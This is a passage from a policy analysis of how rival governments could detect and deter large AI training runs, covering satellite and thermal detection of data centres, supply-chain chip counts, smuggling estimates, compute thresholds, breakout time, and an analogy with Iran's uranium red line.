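Four misses prove little, because a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail. The perfect record on larger sites also doesn't measure false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false leads for every million of them it examined.

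The floor could be lower than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single public analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public researchers lack. An agency can also combine images with informants and intercepted messages.

A search of a whole country would probably do worse, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one with no idea where to look. The Federation of American Scientists, which studied sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, warns that even these may look too generic to find from scratch. Large AI sites usually have conspicuous cooling, but standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A large site can therefore lack this sign without anyone trying to hide it, though Epoch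 AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

As chips improve, more computing also fits under a floor set in megawatts. At Abilene, 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's projection for the fifth Omaha building is right, the same power will support about 50,000 in 2028. A government whose plans stated the floor in H100-equivalents would have to keep raising the number.

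Even 10,000 H100s are enough to break several proposed limits. At 40% utilisation, they would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold of MIRI's ban in three days and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. The cap on cluster speed in *A Narrow Path* is almost exactly at the floor for satellite detection, so satellites might catch a flagrant violation of it. Aguirre's threshold for oversight, about 1,000 H100s, is well below that floor.

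### Electricity and heat

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night. A data centre runs around the clock, so its demand is high and nearly flat, and a utility company can see this in its meter readings. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining these readings with satellite images, because a site that looks like an ordinary building in a photograph may still use a suspicious amount of power.

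However, many other facilities also have flat power demand. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories run day and night, as do cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings full of computers that earn digital money by doing repetitive calculations. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with an estimated total demand of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. A 10 MW AI site would be much smaller than a typical mine. Ordinary data centres could also be mistaken for AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. At 1 MW, the candidates include cold stores, telephone exchanges and large supermarkets, and at 0.1 MW, the United States alone has millions of electricity customers of similar size.

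Getting access to power records is the bigger obstacle for deterrence. The meter readings belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, and a hostile government is unlikely to share them. A rival could try to steal them, but could not count on having them when deciding whether a threshold had been crossed. A site with its own power plant may also barely appear in utility records. Abilene already gets part of its electricity from gas turbines on the campus.

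Heat is easier to observe without permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that infrared satellites could identify working data centres because the temperature of these sites may vary little over the day. Commercial satellites are becoming good enough to try this. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched one that can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, by day or night. SatVu hopes eventually to photograph the same place up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK.

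Thermal images would help show whether a finished building is in use, something ordinary photographs don't settle. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* presents an image that, according to the company, shows exactly which parts of a substation and which cooling units are working. SatVu sells these images, so it has an interest in promoting them. The site pictured is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which does no AI work but gives off heat that looks much like an AI data centre's.

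### When a state is hiding something

The 10 MW floor assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a rival could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect that one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but stress that researchers have barely studied the question. This uncertainty matters because a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs only about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

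*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite and infrared images as only supplementary evidence because a determined state could get around them. It puts more weight on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. The paper still gives images some value because hiding a data centre from them would probably add expense and require more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

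Because data centres can be concealed, a rival that searches and finds nothing has learned little, although finding a large undeclared site would confirm that it exists. The more the rival suspects cheating, the less an empty search reassures it. A state that stays under the agreed limit therefore cannot easily prove that it is complying with satellite images alone.

### What the chips are doing

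A rival that has found a site, measured its cooling correctly and guessed the right chips can estimate the site's capacity, but not how much of it is in use. Satellite images can show how many fans there are but not how fast they are turning. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Telling training from inference is harder still, because the chillers outside look the same either way.

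A campus is not necessarily a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* generally groups buildings less than 10 kilometres apart into one site if they share an owner or operator, and notes that they "may or may not be networked together". A million H100-equivalents at one site could be working on one training run or on thousands of unrelated jobs. The public often doesn't know who is using them, because AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies under secret agreements.

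Intercepting a site's internet traffic would not settle the matter either. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the internal network. External traffic is modest and irregular. Baker and colleagues think that measurements such as power draw may distinguish developing a model from serving it to customers, but too coarsely to check compliance with a rule against one particular kind of development. Their scheme would place the sensors inside the data centre, which requires the suspected state's consent.

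## Counting chips through the supply chain

A rival that cannot find all of a country's data centres can still try to count the chips that go into them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so the rival can use those companies' output, sales and shipments to make a second estimate of the country's computing power.

### A handful of factories

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It also dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative that matches its scale. Only three companies produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.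 Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

The same bottlenecks limit how many chips can exist. By the start of 2026, SK Hynix, which has about 60% of the HBM market, had sold everything it would make that year, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An analyst who knows roughly how much memory the three companies shipped can therefore check an estimate of chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes such a check, which compares the memory, packaging and silicon that the estimated sales would have used with what the industry could supply.

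### From the wafer to the data centre

An AI chip begins as a pattern on a silicon wafer in one of TSMC's factories. TSMC cuts the wafer into *dies*, the bare chips, and mounts them next to stacks of memory. By this point, separate records exist of the wafers, packaging orders and memory deliveries. The companies own these records, which contain the most exact counts anyone has.

The first good public figure is the revenue reported by the chip's designer, such as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers rather than the one that will use them. The servers then cross one or more borders, and customs officials on each side log their value. The servers are installed weeks or months later.

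After that, the owner can resell the chip or move it to another country, and no routine record shows where it is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in location verification, methods that let a regulator determine where a chip is. Until such methods are widespread, records are most complete at the factory and least complete at the data centre, where a rival most needs them.

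### Who owns the world's chips

Epoch AI has the most complete public count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it assigned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese customers as a group owned 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers owned 3.36 million. Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total, though by December 2026 it put its coverage at 46%.

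Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the 15.7 million chips by dividing the designers' revenue among customers, rather than by tracing the chips. About half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and what each company spent on equipment. The estimates cover who owns the chips, not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing power, which Epoch AI credits to the cloud companies that provide it.

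### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten use the remainder to estimate the maximum size of a secret cluster. They expect that more work would identify the owners of much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and that a hidden cluster could hardly contain more than that. Even if this estimate is right, a cluster that size could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, so a hidden project could exceed the highest training limit in any of the published proposals.

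The largest possible hidden cluster may be much smaller than the total number of unaccounted chips, because those chips probably belong to many buyers in many countries, and no single government could gather them all in one place. It could also be larger, because chips can be traced to an owner without their location being known. If a government persuaded a big cloud company to move 200,000 chips into an unmarked building, all of them would still count as traced.

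The remainder is also the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the category it calls "Other", which had inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole bound. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so it omits chips from smaller ones.

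These totals are for the end of 2025 and are already badly out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's own AI chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the AI computing power bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

Governments could keep the remainder from growing if they tracked every new chip from the factory onwards. They would then have to search only for chips sold before the tracking began. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, those older chips would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But a million old H100-equivalents could still be enough to exceed a fixed training limit, however small their share of the stock.

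### The American and Chinese stocks

For deterrence, the country a chip ends up in matters more than the company that owns it. Customs records help trace where chips go, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and then exported. Using these records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimates, adds that the American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share of the chips themselves is higher, at about 18%, but many of them are slower models.

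If the United States had 72% to 75% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, its stock was about 15 million. This figure is rough, partly because the world total is uncertain.

China had acquired about 1.1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then through legal imports and its own factories. Many of the imports were chips Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the two gives a Chinese stock of about 1.8 million, with a range of 1.4 to 2.8 million, and an American lead of roughly eight to one. That range is too narrow because it treats the count of legally imported and domestic chips as nearly certain.

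### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It first added up the publicly alleged cases, two of which dominate the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. All the cases together come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

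Most smuggling presumably never comes to light, so Epoch AI had to guess what share does. Its central guess was 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. After deductions for false allegations and chips that never reached China, this method gave an estimate of 530,000.

The second method started with dealers inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000) and got 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on journalists' investigations, and their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

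Customs records provide another kind of evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), who write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of the Taiwan gap has an innocent explanation. China logs the country where a server was made, Taiwan logs the country it first ships to, and the category includes ordinary servers as well as AI ones.

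The prices are stronger evidence. Servers in the trade with Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers could be worth that much. They calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At a kilowatt each, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the top of Epoch AI's range, though Epoch's estimate is older.

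### Chinese factories and licensed imports

Estimates of China's own production vary by a factor of two or more. For 2025, McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 AI chips and a range of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei might produce as many as 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because American export controls had left it short of high-bandwidth memory. Counting Chinese dies would therefore badly overstate the number of finished chips. For 2026, CNAS averaged two very different forecasts to get the equivalent of 390,000 Nvidia H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s but have more memory.

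Licensed imports should be the easiest to count. In January 2026 the US government began allowing H200 sales to China, capped at half the number sold in the United States, and required every chip to pass through an American testing laboratory first. CNAS calculated that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s under this rule.

Few of the H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centres. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November Reuters report that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. If Beijing released the stored chips, they would add a third to China's stock at the end of 2025, and a rival watching for new factories or smugglers would get no warning.

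### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which an inventory of chips in China misses. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially. That is the most that all customers worldwide could rent, and the share rented by Chinese companies is unknown. An American rule in November 2026 restricted their use of American chips in overseas data centres.

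Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* suggests how much computing power these less visible channels could supply. The research firm compared the American stock with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, wherever it was. It projects a sixfold American lead in 2027, or twelvefold if Washington stopped smuggling, enforced limits on remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. Assuming the American stock is the same in both cases, those three channels would supply half of the computing power available to Chinese companies in the sixfold projection.

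A state would also respond differently to rented chips. If a Chinese company trained a dangerous model on chips in Malaysia or Texas, the United States could ask or order the data centre's owner to cut the company off, so it would not need to sabotage anything in China.

### Who can see what

All the companies at the chokepoints are in the United States or in countries friendly to it, so Washington can obtain records that Beijing cannot. That advantage has failed at least once, in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in breach of American controls, probably because Huawei ordered them through a front company called Sophgo. TSMC knew how many dies it had made but apparently not who would get them. Analysts still cannot tell how many of Huawei's later chips contain TSMC's dies and how many China made itself.

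Washington has poor information about the computing power inside China. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound and left China out of a chart of planned clusters for lack of information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. As China makes more of its own chips, a smaller share of its stock will pass through Taiwan, and the supply-chain method will become less useful for counting it. The Malaysian mismatch, some of the best public evidence of smuggling, came to light only because China publishes its import records, which it could stop doing.

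Beijing has no access to TSMC's order books, but it can learn a lot from the revenue and capital spending that American companies report to investors, and from Epoch AI's public databases. These sources work well for companies that have no reason to hide their chips. If the US government bought chips for a secret project through an obscure contractor, Nvidia's reported sales would include the purchase, but the chips would be among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could not assign to a major owner. That category is nearly twice as large as China's estimated stock, so Beijing could not use these sources to rule out a secret American cluster of several hundred thousand chips.

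## A single training run or a country's whole stock of chips

Even with only a rough count of a rival's chips, a government has to decide what its threat applies to. It could promise to respond when the rival trains a model with more than a certain number of FLOP, when it assembles a cluster above a certain size, or when the country's total stock of chips exceeds a limit. A state reaches these thresholds in reverse order, because it buys chips, then connects some of them, then trains a model. A threshold later in this sequence is closer to the danger but leaves less time to respond.

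| Where the line is | What it measures | When a rival could notice | What it misses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Operations spent on one model | Often only late in the run or after it | AI work outside the run, such as thousands of copies doing research | The developer, its cloud provider, inspectors on site |
| One cluster | Speed of a connected group of chips | Months ahead, during construction | Separate sites that work as one, and what the chips are doing | Satellites for big sites, inspectors for the network |
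| The national stock | Computing capacity of the whole country | Years ahead, as the chips accumulate | How the country uses the chips and how many it could connect | Chip companies, customs officials, intelligence agencies |

### Checking a training run

A limit on training runs still lets a country use a million chips for chatbots and shopping recommendations, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow. It also applies to the activity that produces new models, so a government enforcing it would at least be attacking the right target.

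A breach of a compute limit on a single training run is hard to detect in time. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer secretly plans to use twice that, on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. For the first 29 days, the run looks exactly like a permitted one. It crosses the limit on about day 30 and finishes on day 58. A spy who could read only the operation count would have no violation to report until the run was half over. Developers choose the model size and the amount of data in advance, so a spy who saw the plan could raise the alarm before the run began.

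Inspectors can do better if the host country cooperates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done. Inspectors check the register and add up the chip-hours recorded in it. If the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run, the site passes.

Showing that no training run exceeded the limit is harder when the limit is low. A site with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, needs about 700,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 90% of the month's work. Even accounting for 95% each month would not be enough for long, because the unexplained hours from two months would add up to enough for a forbidden run. Small gaps at several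 sites add up in the same way.

Inspectors could check a register's accuracy by rerunning a sample of the declared work in another data centre. Both governments would have to trust that the developer's secrets would not leak from that data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Without an agreement, a government has to rely on spies, hacked computers and defectors, and it may hesitate to act on what it learns because acting could expose these sources. A limit on training runs makes sense as a rule for states that accept inspectors, but as a trigger between states that don't, it is likely to prompt action too late.

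### Where a cluster ends

A large cluster gives more warning, as the 16 months of visible construction at Abilene showed. But a limit on cluster size only works if both sides agree on which chips belong to the same cluster.

It used to be fairly obvious which chips belonged to a single training run. In ordinary training, all the chips share their corrections to the model after every step, which usually takes seconds, so developers kept them close together on very fast connections. Then the largest runs began to outgrow the power available at one site. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles apart, by a dedicated fibre network so that they could work on the same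 training job.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, counts a set of chips as a single cluster if the chips are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the operator has networked the chips to perform workloads together. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities then applies to the whole set.

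The 25 Gbit/s limit is slow by the standards of AI data centres, where a single H100 often has its own 400 Gbit/s network connection. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 16 trillion bits, which takes nearly 11 minutes to send at 25 Gbit/s. If two sites had to exchange a full set every ten seconds or so, the limit would leave their chips idle almost all the time.

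Separate sites may not have to exchange updates so often. With some methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups merge their results. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team reported that eight groups trained this way matched ordinary training in a small experiment, with 500 times less communication. A year later the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters. That took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, well under MIRI's ban but above the level at which the treaty would require approval. These were small runs, and merging copies less often can make training less efficient. Still, if two sites exchange updates every few hours, an 11-minute delay adds little to the training time.

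The bandwidth test alone would therefore miss some joint training, which is presumably why the draft also includes chips that perform workloads together. Satellites can't show the capacity of a buried cable, and knowing the capacity would not reveal whether the sites at each end were training one model. For sites connected by slow links, the deterring state would again need an insider.

A state bound by a limit would have a reason to spread training across many sites even if this were inefficient. Scher and Thiergart expect developers without restrictions to use a few large data centres, but they think a government breaking an agreement would probably spread the work out, for example across groups of about 5,000 chips. Twenty such groups of H100s would have 100,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation, or perhaps somewhat longer over slow links. Each site would draw about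 5 MW, half the minimum that satellites can detect. No site would exceed a cluster limit of 10,000 or 50,000 chips if the limit applied to each site separately.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They also suggest restricting the connections between chips. For example, inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only enough outside bandwidth to send text to users. That would allow inference while making joint training across groups very inefficient. It would not require access to anybody's code, but someone would have to inspect the cables. The same paper also lists advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

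American regulators faced the boundary problem in their November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days.

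The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition gives no bandwidth figure, which makes the rule harder to evade by installing a slightly slower cable. But cloud companies commonly connect their sites this way for reliability, so a broad reading could cover sites that have never trained a model together. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the government might count them together, and to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers.

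The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to keep these customers from getting computing power that can train or run advanced models. The text exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. A regulator can work with definitions like these because it can question the operator and refuse a licence until it gets an answer. A foreign government considering sabotage would have to decide for itself whether two sites were linked and whether their chips were only running a recommender system.

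### Breakout time

Under a limit on a country's total stock, every chip counts wherever it is installed, so it doesn't matter where one cluster ends and another begins. Countries also build up their stocks over years, which leaves plenty of time for diplomacy. However, a country can own millions of chips and never train anything dangerous, so the size of its stock reveals little about its government's intentions.

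It does reveal something about what the government could do at short notice. Breakout time links the stock to the forbidden run:

breakout time = preparation time + FLOP limit ÷ (chips redirected × speed of each chip × utilisation)

The estimates for the end of 2025 gave China about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and the United States about 15 million. Suppose that either government ordered its companies to turn some of these chips over to one training run, and that the chips reached 40% utilisation. Leaving out preparation, the run would take this long:

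| Chips redirected | To reach 10²⁵ FLOP | To reach 10²⁶ FLOP | To reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of China's stock (180,000) | 39 hours | 16 days | 163 days |
| Half of China's stock (900,000) | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days |
| A tenth of the American stock (1.5 million) | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days |
| Half of the American stock (7.5 million) | 1 hour | 9 hours | 4 days |

The larger redirections are unrealistic as they stand. The chips belong to many companies and vary in type, and nobody has shown that millions of them scattered across a country could train one model at 40% utilisation. The government would have to move customers elsewhere, connect the sites and assemble the data, which could take months. A rival might notice some of this, especially if popular AI services suddenly slowed down.

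But a deterring state can't rely on seeing those preparations. A developer that already trains large models has done most of them for legitimate reasons. If it is running a permitted job of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a cluster of 180,000 H100-equivalents, it can reach 10²⁵ in less than another day by letting the job continue. A cautious state would therefore assume that preparation takes no time.

The same formula also gives the largest number of chips that guarantees a given amount of warning. If a government wants 90 days to notice a run, decide what to do and act, and the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, its rival must be unable to redirect more than about 325,000 H100-equivalents. With a limit of 10²⁵ the number falls to 3,250, and with MIRI's 10²⁴ it is 325. China's estimated stock is more than five times the largest of these figures, and the American stock is 46 times that figure. Neither country can get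 90 days' warning from a training limit unless inspectors or technical locks keep most of the other's chips from being redirected.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Because their treaty lets countries keep their chips, a government that decided to break out might move too quickly for others to stop it. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. That optimism may be reasonable for a treaty with inspectors in every large data centre, but two rivals relying only on threats would face the same short breakout time without inspectors.

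### National totals in American export policy

No government has announced that it will attack a rival for owning too many chips. The closest examples are American proposals to restrict chip sales to China once its total computing power reached a certain share of America's.

In August 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's. Under his plan, set out in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), officials would add China's own chip production to the chips sold into China, using a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies. They could refuse export licences that would push the total over the cap. He argued that earlier controls focused too much on the quality of each chip, which left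 the United States open to "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips".

Moolenaar then halved the figure in a bill introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026). Officials would by default refuse any licence that took China's total above 5% of the hardware in use in the United States. China's total would include chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, along with the much smaller holdings of Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Officials would apply the 5% test separately to processing power, the speed of connections between chips, and memory. This is better than a single total in H100-equivalents, which ignores connection speed and memory. Neither the letter nor the bill explains why 10% or 5% is the right level.

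Whether China was over the 10% cap at the end of 2025 depends on what officials count. Its legal imports and domestic production came to about 8% of the American stock, which is under the cap by the method in Moolenaar's letter. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips raises the share to 12%, and the range of smuggling estimates gives about 9% to 19%. All of these figures are above 5%, even without counting chips rented abroad, so if the estimates are right, the bill would have made refusal the default from the start.

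Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put the American lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so a line at 10 to 1 falls within their uncertainty too. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins advised the previous Commerce Secretary. They favour a ratio in principle, and would aim for about 8 or 9 to 1, but they have doubts about the yearly estimate. American spy agencies are not set up to collect this kind of commercial information, and a mistake would lead officials to wrongly approve or block a year's worth of orders. Because chips last for several years, the effects would continue after the estimate was corrected.

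Phillips-Robins and Tan argue that the government must choose which way to err. They recommend a stricter ratio if officials fear Chinese progress most, and a looser one if they worry more about American companies' lost sales. Either error is tolerable with exports. If the response were sabotage, underestimating the rival's stock would mean missing a violation, while overestimating it could start a conflict with a state that had kept to the limit. A government relying on deterrence would need a much wider gap between its announced limit and the estimate at which it was prepared to act.

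A ratio is also a poor guide to danger, because if the United States doubled its stock, China could double its own without exceeding the limit. Moolenaar's cap of 10% of the American stock would have allowed China 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 20 days. The cap would help preserve an American lead, but it wouldn't prevent either country from building dangerous AI.

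A broader American plan would have set stricter conditions for larger chip exports. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March 2026 that officials were considering whether to require foreign governments to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 chips or more. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified process, while larger ones would have needed prior approval. Freifeld, also of Reuters, described an intermediate condition under which firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have had to provide government-to-government assurances.

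The tiers were far apart. A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the top tier began at about half a million H100-equivalents, enough for 10²⁷ FLOP in two months. The simplified tier still carried some risk, since 1,000 of the chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. But the tiers would have given more warning than a single threshold, because officials would have started asking questions when a buyer placed an order, long before the chips could train anything, and would have increased their scrutiny with the size of the order.

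The Commerce Department sent the draft plan to other agencies in late February but withdrew it on 13 March, and it never took effect. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with national security. If one government could not settle on its own numbers for selling chips, two rivals would find it even harder to agree on numbers that could lead to an attack.

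### Israel's red line for Iranian uranium

States have used a measured quantity as a trigger before. In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He wanted the world to stop Iran before it finished the second of three stages of uranium enrichment, which he predicted would happen by the following spring or summer.

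Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons need about 90%. The second stage in Netanyahu's drawing was enrichment to 20%, which already involves around nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90%. Netanyahu did not give a weight in the speech, but officials and analysts generally took the line to be 240 to 250 kg of uranium gas at 20%, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

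Iran's stock came close to that amount but stayed under it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly measured the material. In August 2012 the IAEA reported that Iran had made 189 kg of the gas and still had 91 kg in that form. By November 2013 Iran had made 410 kg, far more than the supposed limit, but had only 196 kg left as gas because it had converted much of the rest into a solid oxide, which it said was for reactor fuel. That month it reached an interim agreement with six world powers, under which it stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted the remaining gas.

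Deterrence may have worked here, but the threat was at most one reason for Iran's restraint. Iran had a research reactor that used such fuel, and it was under heavy sanctions and negotiating for relief. There was also disagreement about whether it had stayed under the line. In April 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said that Iran had for practical purposes crossed it, while Netanyahu said that it had not. The answer depended partly on whether the oxide counted, since Iran could have turned it back into gas. The same dispute could arise over a limit on chips if a state put some of them in storage or claimed that they were only for inference.

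While the stock of gas stayed below the line, other parts of the programme grew. Between August 2012 and November 2013, Iran went from about 11,500 installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000, including 1,000 of a faster type. Not all were running, but they gave Iran the means to enrich its existing uranium more quickly. By April 2014, US Secretary of State John Kerry put Iran's breakout time at about two months. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement wanted at least a year, so they limited the centrifuges, the stock of uranium and the level of enrichment.

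The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later went well past the 2012 line, enriching uranium to 60% from April 2021. Israel sabotaged Iranian facilities in the years that followed but did not launch its large open attack on the nuclear programme until June 2025, when Iran had about 440 kg of uranium at that level. A rival could fairly conclude from this history that crossing a published line does not bring a prompt or predictable response.

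A state that wants advanced AI would have similar reasons to stay just below a limit and expand whatever the limit didn't cover. If the trigger were a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the state could build several clusters of 95,000 and link them later. If the trigger were the national stock, its companies could rent chips abroad. Israel could also rely on the IAEA to weigh the uranium every few months, but no international body counts chips or reads the records of training runs.

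A developer can shorten a forbidden training run by starting from a partly trained model, much as a country can shorten the path to weapons-grade uranium by starting from uranium enriched to 20%. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, and a developer with 900,000 H100-equivalents stops training at 9 × 10²⁶ and saves the model, which breaks no rule. Reaching the limit on those chips would take 33 days from scratch, but a little over three from the saved copy. A government that needed a month to respond would have to set its trigger at a small fraction of the compute it feared, or find a way to limit the chips as well.

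## Commercial data-centre construction and false alarms

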